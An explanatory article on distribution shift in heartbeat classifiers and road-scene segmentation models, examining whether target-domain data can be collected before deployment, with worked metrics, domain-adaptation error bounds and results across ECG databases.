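# Distribution shift in clinical and traffic-scene models: why target data cannot always be collected in advance and what that means for deployment

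## Distribution shift and the claim about target data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A heartbeat classifier may be trained on a few dozen people and then used on someone whose heart beats in a pattern none of them had. A model that finds the road in camera images may be trained on sunny streets and then used in snow. Errors usually increase in such cases, and the obvious remedy is to collect data from the new patient or weather and train on that too.

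For some uses, it may not be possible to collect target data in advance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Domain Generalization*, a survey of methods for training models that must work on unfamiliar data. In biomedical applications, where data differ from patient to patient, they call it "impractical to collect each new patient's data in advance". In traffic-scene analysis, they call it "infeasible" to collect data for all scenes and all possible weather conditions.

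### What the two models do and how researchers score them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A heartbeat classifier takes a short stretch of it and returns the type of one beat. In the version that Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *TransECG-SSL*, built, the input is 256 readings from one ECG lead: one second of signal, centred on the beat's main spike. The output is one of five classes:

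- N, normal
- S, supraventricular ectopic: a beat that starts in the wrong place, above the heart's lower chambers
- V, ventricular ectopic: a beat that starts in the lower chambers
- F, fusion: a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat
- Q, unknown, or paced by a pacemaker

Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, feed their classifier 138 bits that summarise the beat's shape and its distance from neighbouring beats. They also exclude four recordings that contain paced beats, which leaves only 15 examples of class Q, and they drop that class.

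Plain accuracy is a poor score here because most beats are normal. Both groups use the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard set of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. In Ayyub and colleagues' test set, 33,668 of 39,520 beats are normal, so a program that labels every beat normal would be 85.2% accurate without detecting a single arrhythmia.

Macro-F1 exposes such a program. For each class, precision is the share of the program's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true beats of that class that it finds. Then

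F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The always-normal program has a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 1 on class N, which gives an F1 of 0.920. On each of the other four classes its F1 is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.920 / 5 = 0.184.

A semantic segmentation model takes a whole camera image and assigns a class to every pixel. *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses 19 classes, including road, building, sky, person and bicycle. Images in Cityscapes, one of its test sets, are 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the model classifies about two million pixels per image.

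The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a bicycle covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as bicycle, 60 of them correctly. The overlap is 60 pixels and the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU is 50%. F1 on the same pixels would be 67%, and IoU is lower than F1 whenever there is any error and any overlap. Researchers add up the pixels over the whole test set, compute one IoU per class, and average over the classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

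Yue and colleagues report per-class IoU for a network trained in the ordinary way on images from a computer game and tested on Cityscapes. Road scores 84.5% and bicycle 1.2%. Averaging the 19 figures gives an mIoU of about 32.5%, but road, building, vegetation, sky and car average 78%, while the other fourteen classes, which include people, riders and traffic signs, average 16%.

### Domains, and three ways they differ

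*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X and their correct labels Y. This distribution determines how often each input occurs and how often each label goes with it. One patient's heartbeats form a domain, and so do one city's street images in fog. A source domain supplies training data, and a target domain is where the model will be used. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) differs between the source and the target.

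Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the smallest average error on the pooled source data. If the source and target distributions are the same and the sample is large, a small error on the source data implies a small error on the target data. This inference fails under distribution shift, and how it fails depends on which part of P(X,Y) has changed.

**The inputs change.** Here P(X) differs, but the same input still calls for the same label. Muandet and colleagues classified blood cells by type. The cells' measured attributes vary between patients, for biological and technical reasons, but a cell with given attributes is the same type in every patient. On the road, fog obscures a car's colour and outline without changing its correct label. Muandet and colleagues explain that such a shift can do harm even though the correct rule is unchanged, because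 a model that only approximates the rule will fit the inputs it learned from, and a new patient's cells may lie where the fit is bad.

**The classes change in frequency.** P(Y) differs, while each class looks the same as before. In the blood data of Muandet and colleagues, the cells of interest made up between 10% and 30% of a patient's sample. Heartbeat databases also differ in this way, partly by design. According to *Lightweight Deep Learning Architecture for Multi-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, the makers of MIT-BIH drew 23 of its recordings at random and chose the other 25 for their less common arrhythmias. In traffic scenes, cyclists are common in city centres and nearly absent from motorways.

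**The same input can need a different label.** A bundle branch block is a conduction fault that makes every beat wide. Beats that start in the lower chambers are also wide. The standard grouping of beat types, which *ECG heartbeat classification using progressive moving average transform* sets out, counts bundle branch block beats as class N. A wide beat may therefore be class N in one patient and a similar one class V in another, and a one-second window may not hold enough information to tell them apart. Labels can also differ because annotators follow different conventions. Ayyub and colleagues list annotation practice among the differences between ECG databases. In road images, one team might label a pickup as a car and another as a truck.

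These cases overlap more than the list suggests. Zhou and colleagues point out that P(X) can change without changing P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, when the input causes the label, but not when the label causes the input. In diagnosis, the label mostly causes the input, since the fault in the heart produces the trace. A change in class frequency then changes the best label for an ambiguous beat, even though the definitions of the labels stay the same.

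The MIT-BIH test set used by Ayyub and colleagues has 920 supraventricular (S) beats and 33,668 normal ones. Their test set from SVDB, a database that specialises in supraventricular arrhythmia, has 4,028 and 53,575. If a particular beat shape occurred in 20% of S beats and 1% of normal beats in both sets, and other classes were ignored, a beat of that shape would have about a 35% probability of being S in MIT-BIH and about 60% in SVDB. The more likely class would change from normal to S even though the shape was equally common within each class in both sets.

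A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues shows what target data can and cannot reveal about all this. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, restate it for problems with two classes:

target error ≤ source error + 2d + λ.

Here d is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of inputs, and λ measures how far their correct labels disagree on the same inputs. Unlabelled recordings from a new patient give some information about d, though Wang and colleagues note that this particular distance is hard to estimate from limited samples. Without an assumption about how the labels behave, the recordings give no information about λ, and a cardiologist has to label some beats to estimate it.

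Most of the field assumes that P(Y|X) stays roughly stable. Muandet and colleagues assume this too, but they concede that the assumption fails in many applications and that they did not know how to generalize to unseen domains when it fails.

### Four settings and one question

Research on shift goes under several names, and what separates them is which target data a method uses, and when.

| Setting | Target data the method uses | When |
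|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled examples, on the assumption that source and target are one distribution | In training |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs, usually without labels | In training |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive, singly or in small batches | During use |
| Domain generalization | None | Never |

If target data cannot be collected beforehand, the methods in the first two rows cannot be used. Test-time adaptation still can, since it needs only the inputs the model would receive anyway. Zhou and colleagues expect it to outperform domain generalization for that reason, but note that it needs enough computing power on the device and may be too slow for real-time use.

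Whether a method has used target data can depend on what counts as a domain. Ayyub and colleagues train the main part of their network on unlabelled beats from one database and freeze it. They then fit a small classifier on labelled beats from a second database and test on other patients from that database. The method has used labelled target data if a domain is a database, but no target data if a domain is a patient, since it used nothing from the test patients. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second is relevant to future patients.

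Choosing among trained models based on their performance on target data also uses that data. Yue and colleagues trained one network without any Cityscapes images and selected the final version in two ways. The version selected on images from a different set of real streets scored 36.1% mIoU on Cityscapes, while the version selected on Cityscapes itself scored 38.6%. The 2.5-point difference came from model selection alone.

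### What stands behind the claim

In their survey, Zhou and colleagues cite one paper for each of their two examples: Muandet and colleagues for the patients, and Yue and colleagues for the weather. Neither paper measures how hard it is to collect target data, and neither quite makes the claim they cite it for.

Muandet and colleagues studied flow cytometry, the measurement of single blood cells, for which other researchers had first posed the problem. They write that sorting cells by hand is very time-consuming for an expert, and that domain adaptation has to start afresh for every new patient, which can be slow "in medical diagnosis where time is a valuable asset". They don't say how many hours either takes. Their second complaint is about repeating the work, and it presupposes that the new patient's data are available, since a classifier can't be adapted to cells that haven't been measured.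 Their experiment could not have tested the survey's claim, because it used existing samples from 30 transplant patients, 10 for training and 20 for testing.

Yue and colleagues write that it is "almost impossible for a car manufacturer to know in advance" in which city, in what weather or at what time of day a vehicle will drive. They give no citation or figures for this claim. A few pages later they suggest that a manufacturer may well collect images in Los Angeles and New York to choose among its models, while its cars also drive in San Francisco and many other cities. They therefore assume that the manufacturer can collect data in some places but lacks a full list of the places where its cars will drive.

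The survey itself adds no evidence. It repeats the point about patients in its history of the field and the point about road scenes in its review of datasets. Near the end, it makes the stronger claim that collecting training data that cover all possible domains is "impossible". Wang and colleagues, in a survey written at about the same time, also state without a reference that collecting data from all possible domains is expensive and can be impossible.

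None of this makes the survey's claim false, since a clinic plainly has no recordings of a person it has never examined. But the cited papers support narrower claims, that adapting to each patient takes time and that a carmaker cannot foresee every condition. A hospital can address the first problem if it has ten minutes to record and label a new patient's heartbeats, and a carmaker can at least partly address the second by restricting where and when its system may drive.

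## What "cannot be collected in advance" means

The survey's claim about target data is one premise of a longer argument:

1. The target domain differs from the source domains in ways that raise the model's error.
2. No one can get data from the target before deployment.
3. Without such data, no one can bound the model's error on the target, unless some assumption links the target to the sources.

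Therefore some uses of the model will rest on an assumption, not on a measurement.

Bounding the error means proving an upper limit on it that is low enough to be useful. Premise 1 can be tested by experiments on patients and road images, and Premise 3 is a mathematical claim with a short proof. Premise 2 is harder to judge because "cannot" covers several obstacles and "data" covers both inputs and labels.

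### Why the data may be missing

Zhou and colleagues describe target data as often "difficult to obtain or even unknown" before deployment. There are at least five ways this can happen:

- The target does not exist yet. Next January's snowstorm has not formed, and a patient who will have a heart attack next spring does not yet have the damaged heart that will shape the trace.
- The target exists, but no one knows which one it is. Next week's patients are alive today, but the hospital can't tell them apart from everyone else in town. The carmaker that Yue and colleagues describe has the same problem with streets.
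- There are too many combinations. A company can film any one city at any one hour in any one kind of weather, but not every combination of the three.
- The target is too rare or too dangerous to record. Doctors do not provoke a lethal heart rhythm to get training data, and few companies would send a driver into freezing fog at motorway speed for the pictures.
- Cost, consent or law stands in the way. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, start from rural patients who live far from the research hospitals whose data train diagnostic models. These patients exist and are easy to find, but data about them are scarce.

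### Inputs, labels and three deadlines

Inputs and labels can be missing separately. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott set out to classify the cells in a new patient's blood, the problem that gave rise to research on domain generalization. The laboratory has already measured between 10,000 and 100,000 of the patient's cells by the time they need classifying, but a pathologist has to assign the labels by hand. Their method uses the unlabelled cells to adjust the classifier to that patient. It therefore needs target data, but the laboratory doesn't have to collect any specially.

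"In advance" is ambiguous too. It can mean before training, before the developer releases the model, or before anyone uses the model on this patient or in this storm. The table shows what data from a particular patient or storm could exist at each point.

| | Before training | Before release | Before this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient: heartbeats | None | None | A short recording, if there is time |
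| New patient: labels | None | None | Some, if a cardiologist is free |
| New storm: images | None | None | The first frames, from this car or one ahead |
| New storm: labels | None | None | None |

A hospital can usually wait a few minutes before switching on a patient's heartbeat classifier, while a cardiologist does the classifier's job by labeling the beats recorded in that time. A car driving into a storm can also receive images of it, but no one can label two million pixels before the car has to act on them.

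The table would look different for a broader target, such as heavy snow in Oslo. A company that trained its model on summer images could film Oslo in the winter before release and test the model on those images. Its cars would drive in later storms than the ones it filmed, so treating both as one domain is an assumption, though often a mild one.

### Why the error cannot be bounded without an assumption

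Suppose a model will be used on heartbeats wider than any from the source patients. Two possible targets could have exactly the same wide beats, all ventricular in target A and all normal in target B. Both targets are consistent with the source data, which contain no beats this wide.

For each beat the model gives one answer, which is wrong in at least one of the two targets. Its error rates on A and B therefore add up to at least 100%, and average at least 50%. This is true of any model, however much source data it had. Unlabelled recordings from the target don't help, because A and B produce the same ones. If only 30% of the target's beats lie outside the source data, those beats alone lead to an error rate of at least 15% on one of the two targets.

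A cardiologist might call target B absurd because very wide beats are rarely normal. The cardiologist may well be right, but this objection relies on knowledge about labels outside the range of the source data, which is the kind of assumption premise 3 allows.

Adding more source domains does not remove the problem. Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the observed populations are identical and a new one differs markedly from them, there is little reason to expect what was learned from them to apply to it. They assume no link between populations and accept a weaker guarantee that, on a new population, the model will do about as well as the worst classifier that still fits all the sources. If many different classifiers fit the sources, this guarantee allows a large error.

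A model can also fail in the target on inputs that the sources contain. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who knows the full source distribution and the target's full input distribution can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if some assumption determines P(Y|X) there.

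The beat shape from the earlier example, found in 20% of supraventricular (S) beats and 1% of normal ones, shows why. Counting only these two classes, it makes up about 1.5% of the beats in the MIT-BIH test set. If a hospital finds it in 2.3% of its own unlabelled beats, one explanation is that S beats are more common there, while each class looks the same as before. About 60% of the beats with this shape would then be S. Another explanation is that the shape itself is more common and P(Y|X) is unchanged, in which case about 35% would be S. These percentages are also the error rates, on beats with this shape, of a model that labels them all normal. The unlabelled beats are the same under both explanations, so collecting more of them cannot show which error rate is right.

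Premise 2 can therefore also be weaker than it looks, because the argument holds even if target inputs are plentiful, as long as the labels are missing.

### What target inputs and target labels each provide

The bound that Wang and colleagues restate has a better-known version, with terms that are easier to estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for problems with two classes,

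target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error,

apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The bound applies to a chosen family of classifiers, from which training picks one. Half the divergence is the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

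The proof takes three steps. Call the trained model h and the classifier with the best joint error h*.

- Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
- By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence.
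- Whenever they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Source data are enough to estimate the first term. Estimating the divergence requires target inputs but not their labels, since we can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. The divergence is easier to estimate than the distance d in the other version, because d covers every possible set of inputs. The best joint error includes an error rate on the target, so estimating it requires target labels. For a patient who has not arrived, the divergence and the best joint error are both unknown.

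*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no method can do without any of these terms. One of its examples, adapted here to round numbers, has 200 points along a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. All source points have the label 0 and all target points the label 1. Each classifier in the family has a single cut-off and answers 1 below it and 0 above it. Training on the source puts the cut-off below every point, so the model always answers 0 and makes no source errors.

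Two such classifiers disagree only on points between their cut-offs, and any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Half the divergence is therefore 1/100, or 1%. But no cut-off works well for both domains, so the lowest joint error is 99%. With a source error of 0%, the bound is 0% + 1% + 99% = 100%, and the model does get every target point wrong.

No point in this example has different labels in the two domains, so P(Y|X) is stable, as most of the field assumes. The divergence between the two domains' inputs is also small. The first impossibility theorem shows that a stable P(Y|X) and a small best joint error do not guarantee success, and the second shows the same for a stable P(Y|X) and a small divergence. In both cases, for any learning method and any amount of source data and target inputs, there is a target on which the method has at least a 50%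 chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The proofs use pairs of targets like A and B above.

Using target inputs can even increase a model's error on the target. In another pair of examples from the same paper, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ε set to 0.1, the correct source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, and all the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Plain training with a single cut-off places it at 0.7, with label 1 below and 0 above, so every target input is labelled 0. A common remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs, moves the cut-off to 1, so every target input is labelled 1. If the target's labels match the source's in that region, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If they are the opposite, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The target inputs are identical in both cases, so they cannot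 show whether reweighting will help.

Target inputs are still useful. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which these inputs provably reduce the number of labelled source examples a method needs. Unlabelled inputs can also support a practical bound on error if combined with an assumption about labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. They add the rise in disagreement from source to target to the model's source error. This sum, plus a sampling term, bounds the target error if the true labels are no less favourable to the model than the critic's answers. The bound held almost every time in their tests on image datasets, whereas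 they describe older divergence bounds as usually too loose to be useful. But they write that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions", and their method can't start until target inputs arrive.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the source-error term from the bound by changing the training objective. The best joint error remains in the bound, and in general it still cannot be estimated without target labels.

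The number of labels needed to replace the assumption depends on the guarantee one wants. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that may return several plausible labels. Its procedure guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the answer includes the true label for a chosen share of the examples in every class. For five heartbeat classes, a 90% share and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 51 labelled target beats per class. If a class has fewer, the procedure has to include it in every answer. It would therefore always list fusion as a possibility for a patient who has had no fusion beats to label.

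### Assuming one population of domains

The assumption most often used to link targets to sources is that all domains come from one population. In Blanchard, Lee and Scott's formal version, each patient's distribution is drawn at random from a distribution over distributions, and that patient's cells are then drawn from the patient's own distribution. Past and future patients are independent draws of the same kind. They thought this reasonable for blood samples because nearly every cell type tends to score high or low on the same attributes in all patients. A longer version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), credits the two-stage model to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000.

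Under this assumption, each patient is treated like a single example in ordinary learning, and tests on a random sample of patients support conclusions about the rest. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) asked how many domains a learner must see before its model has an acceptable error on nearly all new ones. They assume that at least one classifier in the family does acceptably on every domain, with some margin to spare. The number of domains needed then grows at most in proportion to the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, times a factor that depends on the margin. For neural networks the VC dimension is typically enormous, so this upper limit is little help to someone with a few dozen patients, though the number needed may be much smaller. They require acceptable error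 on nearly all domains, rather than a low average, because an average error of 25% could come from a model that is perfect on three quarters of domains and wrong about everything on the rest.

A new patient can fall outside the range of the collected data even when they come from the same population. Suppose a developer has data from 43 patients, about as many as MIT-BIH has without the paced recordings, and a 44th patient arrives from that population. Take any one measurement, such as the width of the patient's widest beat, and assume there are no ties. Before anyone looks at the values, each of the 44 patients is equally likely to have the largest one, so the new patient exceeds all the others with probability 1/44, or about 2.3%.

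A heartbeat classifier works with many measurements at once. If 20 of them were independent, the probability that the new patient exceeds all 43 on at least one would be

1 − (43/44)^20 ≈ 37%.

Counting values below the previous minimum as well raises this to about 61%. The true figures are probably lower because real ECG measurements are correlated. The developer would need about 390 patients to bring the 37% down to 5%. A value outside the previous range may not cause an error, but the source data contain no examples in that region.

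The calculation requires only that the 44 patients be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) applies a similar condition to groups and to the observations within them to obtain guarantees for a new group. Patients at a single hospital may be close to exchangeable. The patients in MIT-BIH are not, because its makers did not choose them all at random. Cities are not exchangeable either when a company films the easiest ones first and harder ones later.

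Even when the assumption is true, it can be of little practical use. According to *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019), a practical number of source domains is too small to give an informative estimate of the average error over the whole population of domains. Data from four cities provides a sample of only four domains, however many images each city supplies.

Other proposed links assume that the target is a mixture of the sources, or that known transformations of the source data produce it. *Multi-dimensional domain generalization with low-rank structures* (Li and Zhang, 2023) addresses the problem of too many combinations. The method arranges groups in a table with several dimensions, fits a linear model to each group that has data, and fills in the empty cells by assuming that the table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, the missing entry follows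 by proportion. If a coefficient is 2 on a clear day, 4 in fog by day and 6 on a clear night, it must be 12 in fog at night. This would fail if fog at night had an effect beyond the separate effects of fog and darkness, which it does, because headlights light up the fog in front of the camera.

Other work assumes that the domains share a causal structure. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that this assumption is not always enough to determine the target error, and proposes a method that estimates the worst case instead. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites a proof that, even in a simple linear setting, generalization is impossible if the causal features of the target do not overlap with those of the sources.

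### Has no one paid for the data?

One objection to Premise 2 is that "cannot" often means "has not been paid for". For example, Garg and colleagues call collecting fresh target labels "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming", which is a statement about budgets and schedules.

The objection is right where cost is the obstacle. A health service could record rural patients if it chose to spend the money, so a developer who says that their data cannot be collected is describing a decision not to spend it. Money alone can't overcome a patient's refusal or a legal ban. But patients can later agree and legislators can change rules, so data that cannot be collected this year may be available in a few years.

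The objection is partly right for rare and dangerous conditions. Longer recording catches more rare events, hospitals can keep traces of the lethal heart rhythms that occur anyway, and a test track can safely reproduce some kinds of bad weather. A company can collect data for any particular combination of conditions but not for all of them, and it can start with the most common or the most dangerous. Restricting where a car may drive leaves the carmaker less uncertain about the conditions it will meet, but also limits the car's use.

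No budget is large enough to collect images of next January's storm in advance, because the storm does not exist yet. A team can collect images of earlier storms, but these count as target data only if the new storm belongs to the same domain. Adding images of more kinds of storms can make that assumption safer, but the team cannot check it until the new storm arrives.

With ten minutes of labelled heartbeats from a new patient, the hospital no longer has to assume that this patient resembles the previous 43, but it still has to assume that the patient's later heartbeats will resemble the labelled ones.

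## New patients: the case from biomedical signals

In 2011 Blanchard and colleagues described the problem of unseen patients in a routine laboratory task, sorting blood cells. Patients differed only slightly in this task. Heartbeats are a harder case because the same trace can mean different things in different people.

### Sorting blood cells

A flow cytometer measures several physical and chemical properties of every cell in a blood sample. To diagnose leukaemia, a pathologist wants only the lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, because other cells can confound the analysis. An expert therefore isolates the lymphocytes first, a step called gating. They plot the cells on two measurements at a time, draw a line or polygon to cut away unwanted cells, and repeat this with other pairs of measurements. Lymphocytes lie in a slightly different place on each patient's plots, so the expert can't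 simply reuse the last patient's polygons, and a modern laboratory sees dozens of cases a day.

In all patients, lymphocytes tend to scatter little light sideways and carry a lot of the surface protein CD45. Laboratories also keep sorted samples from past patients, which a classifier can learn from.

The classifier that Blanchard and colleagues designed takes two inputs: the cell to be labelled and the whole unlabelled sample it came from. It compares the new cell with labelled cells from past patients, and the weight of each comparison is a product:

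weight = similarity of the two patients' samples × similarity of the two cells.

The method gives the most weight to past cells that resemble the new cell and came from patients whose samples resemble the new patient's. It therefore needs no labels from the new patient and no retraining. Setting the patient-similarity factor to 1 for every pair of patients gives ordinary training on the pooled cells.

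The training data were 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients, and the test data included 25 new patients. The pooled classifier mislabelled 1.41% of the unused cells from the 10 training patients and 2.32% of the cells from the 25 new ones. The error was about two thirds higher for the new patients, which supports premise 1, although the training patients' cells may by chance have been easier to classify. The classifier that also used the patient's sample had an error of 2.29% on the new patients, only 0.03 percentage points lower.

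Muandet and colleagues followed in 2013 with DICA, a method that transforms the measurements to make patients' distributions more alike while keeping the information that predicts the label. They tested it on their 30 transplant patients, looking for a cell type linked to graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the recipient. They trained on 29 patients and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each patient. The pooled classifier had an average accuracy of 92.0%. Combining DICA with the sample-aware classifier gave 94.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 8.2 to 3.8 points, so fewer patients probably had very bad results.

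These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that never labelled a cell as a target would score between 70% and 90%. *Domain Generalization via Domain-based Covariance Minimization* (2021) retested DICA on the same data, with 200 cells per patient, and reported an AUC of 0.56. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random target cell above a random non-target cell, so guessing gives 0.50.

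Muandet and colleagues also tried to predict doctors' ratings of Parkinson's symptoms from 16 measurements of a patient's voice. They had about 200 recordings from each of 42 people and trained on the recordings from 30 of those people. For the rating of movement symptoms, the typical error on new patients was 9.58 points with pooled training, 8.82 with simple linear regression and 8.40 with DICA. Muandet and colleagues report that DICA's advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant.

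### Why heartbeats differ between people

An ECG electrode measures voltage on the skin, so the trace depends on where the electrode sits and what lies between it and the heart. Moving an electrode a few centimetres can change the height and shape of the main spike. Fat and lung tissue weaken the signal, and the heart sits at a different angle in a broad chest than in a narrow one. Like conduction faults, drugs can change the shape of beats. Digoxin, a heart drug, alters the segment after the main spike, and some arrhythmia drugs widen the spike.

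Recording equipment also differs between databases. MIT-BIH has two channels at 360 readings per second (PhysioNet, *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*), while INCART, a database from St Petersburg, has 12 leads at 257 readings per second (PhysioNet, *St.-Petersburg Institute of Cardiological Technics 12-lead Arrhythmia Database*). Ayyub and colleagues converted both to 256 readings per second and used the first lead in each file. This equalises the sampling rate but doesn't correct for leads that record the heart from different positions.

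A heartbeat's class depends partly on the beats around it, unlike a blood cell's type. A supraventricular (S) beat usually has nearly the same shape as the patient's normal beats and stands out because it comes early. What counts as early depends on the patient's usual rhythm.

Even a system given the surrounding beats often misses S beats. *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 4 billion parameters, which receives ten seconds of ECG, a picture of the trace and measurements of each beat. On the MIT-BIH test recordings, the system labelled 1,173 of 1,833 S beats as normal.

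Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, has similar problems. Skull thickness, the folds of the brain's surface and the fit of the electrode cap affect the signal, and seizures start in different parts of the brain in different people. *Kernel Methods for Transfer Learning* (Scott, 2019) lists the prediction of imminent seizures as a possible use of the blood-cell method. Labelled seizures from a new patient are especially hard to collect in advance because the patient has to have the seizures first.

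### Splits that mix patients

To test how well a heartbeat classifier works on new people, researchers have to keep some people out of training. The usual way to do this on MIT-BIH comes from de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly's *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features* (2004). They excluded the four recordings with paced beats and divided the other 44 into 22 for training and 22 for testing, with about 50,000 beats in each half. This is called an inter-patient split because it is meant to keep each patient's recordings in only one half.

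The split has a small flaw. According to PhysioNet, recordings 201 and 202 came from the same man, but 201 is in the training half and 202 is in the test half. Ayyub and colleagues avoided this by splitting by person instead of by recording.

Many studies have instead pooled all the beats and divided them at random. Li and colleagues trained one standard neural network both ways, and measured its recall on the two classes that classifiers most often miss:

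| Beat class | Random split of beats | Inter-patient split |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (S) | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion (F) | 87.5% | 0.5% |

0.5% of the 388 fusion beats in the inter-patient test set is about two beats. The network's overall accuracy on that set was 83.9%, while a program that labels every beat normal would reach 89%.

The random split leaks information because one person's beats resemble each other. If a random 80% of beats go into training, a test beat has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. That neighbour was recorded about a second earlier or later, from the same patient through the same electrodes, and often has the same label. The network can therefore do well on the test set by memorising what each patient's beats look like, which does not help it classify beats from a new patient.

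Some of the difference may come from having fewer training examples. The training half of the inter-patient split contains only 942 S beats and 415 fusion beats, and a random split can leave more of them for training. But a drop from 87.5% to 0.5% is too large for this to explain most of it, and the network's score on new patients is low whatever the cause.

The 2004 system from de Chazal and colleagues still compares well with DeepArrhythmia. It detected 75.9% of the S beats in the test half, or about 1,400 of 1,837. Only 38.5% of the beats it labelled S were correct, which left about 2,200 false alarms. Its F1 on S beats was 0.51, against 0.39 for DeepArrhythmia on the same test recordings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2004 system received beats that people had located by hand, and Li and colleagues tuned DeepArrhythmia for overall accuracy. Still, S beats in new patients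 remain hard to detect after two decades of larger models.

### From one database to another

Li and colleagues also trained their system on each of four databases and tested it on all four. SVDB is the supraventricular database described earlier, and VitalDB contains recordings made during surgery. The table shows percent accuracy on a 10% sample of each test set. Even when the training and test databases are the same, the test patients were not in the training data.

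| Trained on | MIT-BIH | SVDB | INCART | VitalDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 95.2 | 92.7 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| SVDB | 93.5 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 64.8 |
| INCART | 92.4 | 89.4 | 97.9 | 67.4 |
| VitalDB | 58.4 | 9.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| Every beat called normal (estimate) | 88.3 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 67.4 |

The last row is inferred from the results of a support vector machine (SVM) that Li and colleagues also put through the same test. The SVM scored exactly 67.35% on VitalDB regardless of which of the other three databases it was trained on, and its scores on the other databases repeat in the same way. A classifier that labels every beat normal would produce this pattern.

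Only five of the twelve transfers between databases scored higher than the always-normal program, and the system trained on INCART matched its score on VitalDB. A system with a lower score can still be more useful, since it may find real arrhythmias as well as raise false alarms. Li and colleagues report that their system kept finding abnormal beats in most transfers. The 9.4% score is a plain failure, which they attribute to the system predicting one abnormal class too often. That class is probably S, which makes up 28.6% of the beats in VitalDB and 6.6% in SVDB.

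Ayyub and colleagues found smaller losses, but they fitted the final classifier, on top of their pretrained network, with labels from the database they tested on. Their main score, balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes), fell by 1.6 to 9.1 points when they pretrained on a different database. Even when they pretrained, fitted and tested on INCART alone, the classifier did badly on rare classes, finding about 10% of S beats and none of the 72 fusion beats.

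Results across databases support premise 1 more than premise 2. A new database differs in equipment, annotators and class frequencies as well as patients, and a hospital can record and label data from some of its own patients before it starts using a classifier. It can't do this for future patients, so the inter-patient results are better evidence for the argument as a whole.

### Would a larger database contain everyone?

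One objection to premise 2 is that a model doesn't need data from a particular patient if its training data already include someone similar. More training data did help with blood cells. Scott reports a test on 35 patients, with 5,000 cells from each, in which the classifier learned from 34 patients and was tested on the one left out. The pooled classifier's error was 1.71%, compared with 2.32% in the earlier test with 10 training patients and 1,000 cells from each. The sample-aware classifier's error was 1.67%, and it did better than pooling on 26 of the 35 patients. The extra data reduced the error far more than knowledge of the new patient's sample did, though the larger test had both more patients and more cells per patient.

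The kind of heartbeat data has mattered more than the amount. VitalDB has 482 recordings and 640,107 beats, several times as many as any of the other three datasets, yet it was the worst source in the table above. Data from surgical patients under anaesthesia may not generalise well to people going about their day.

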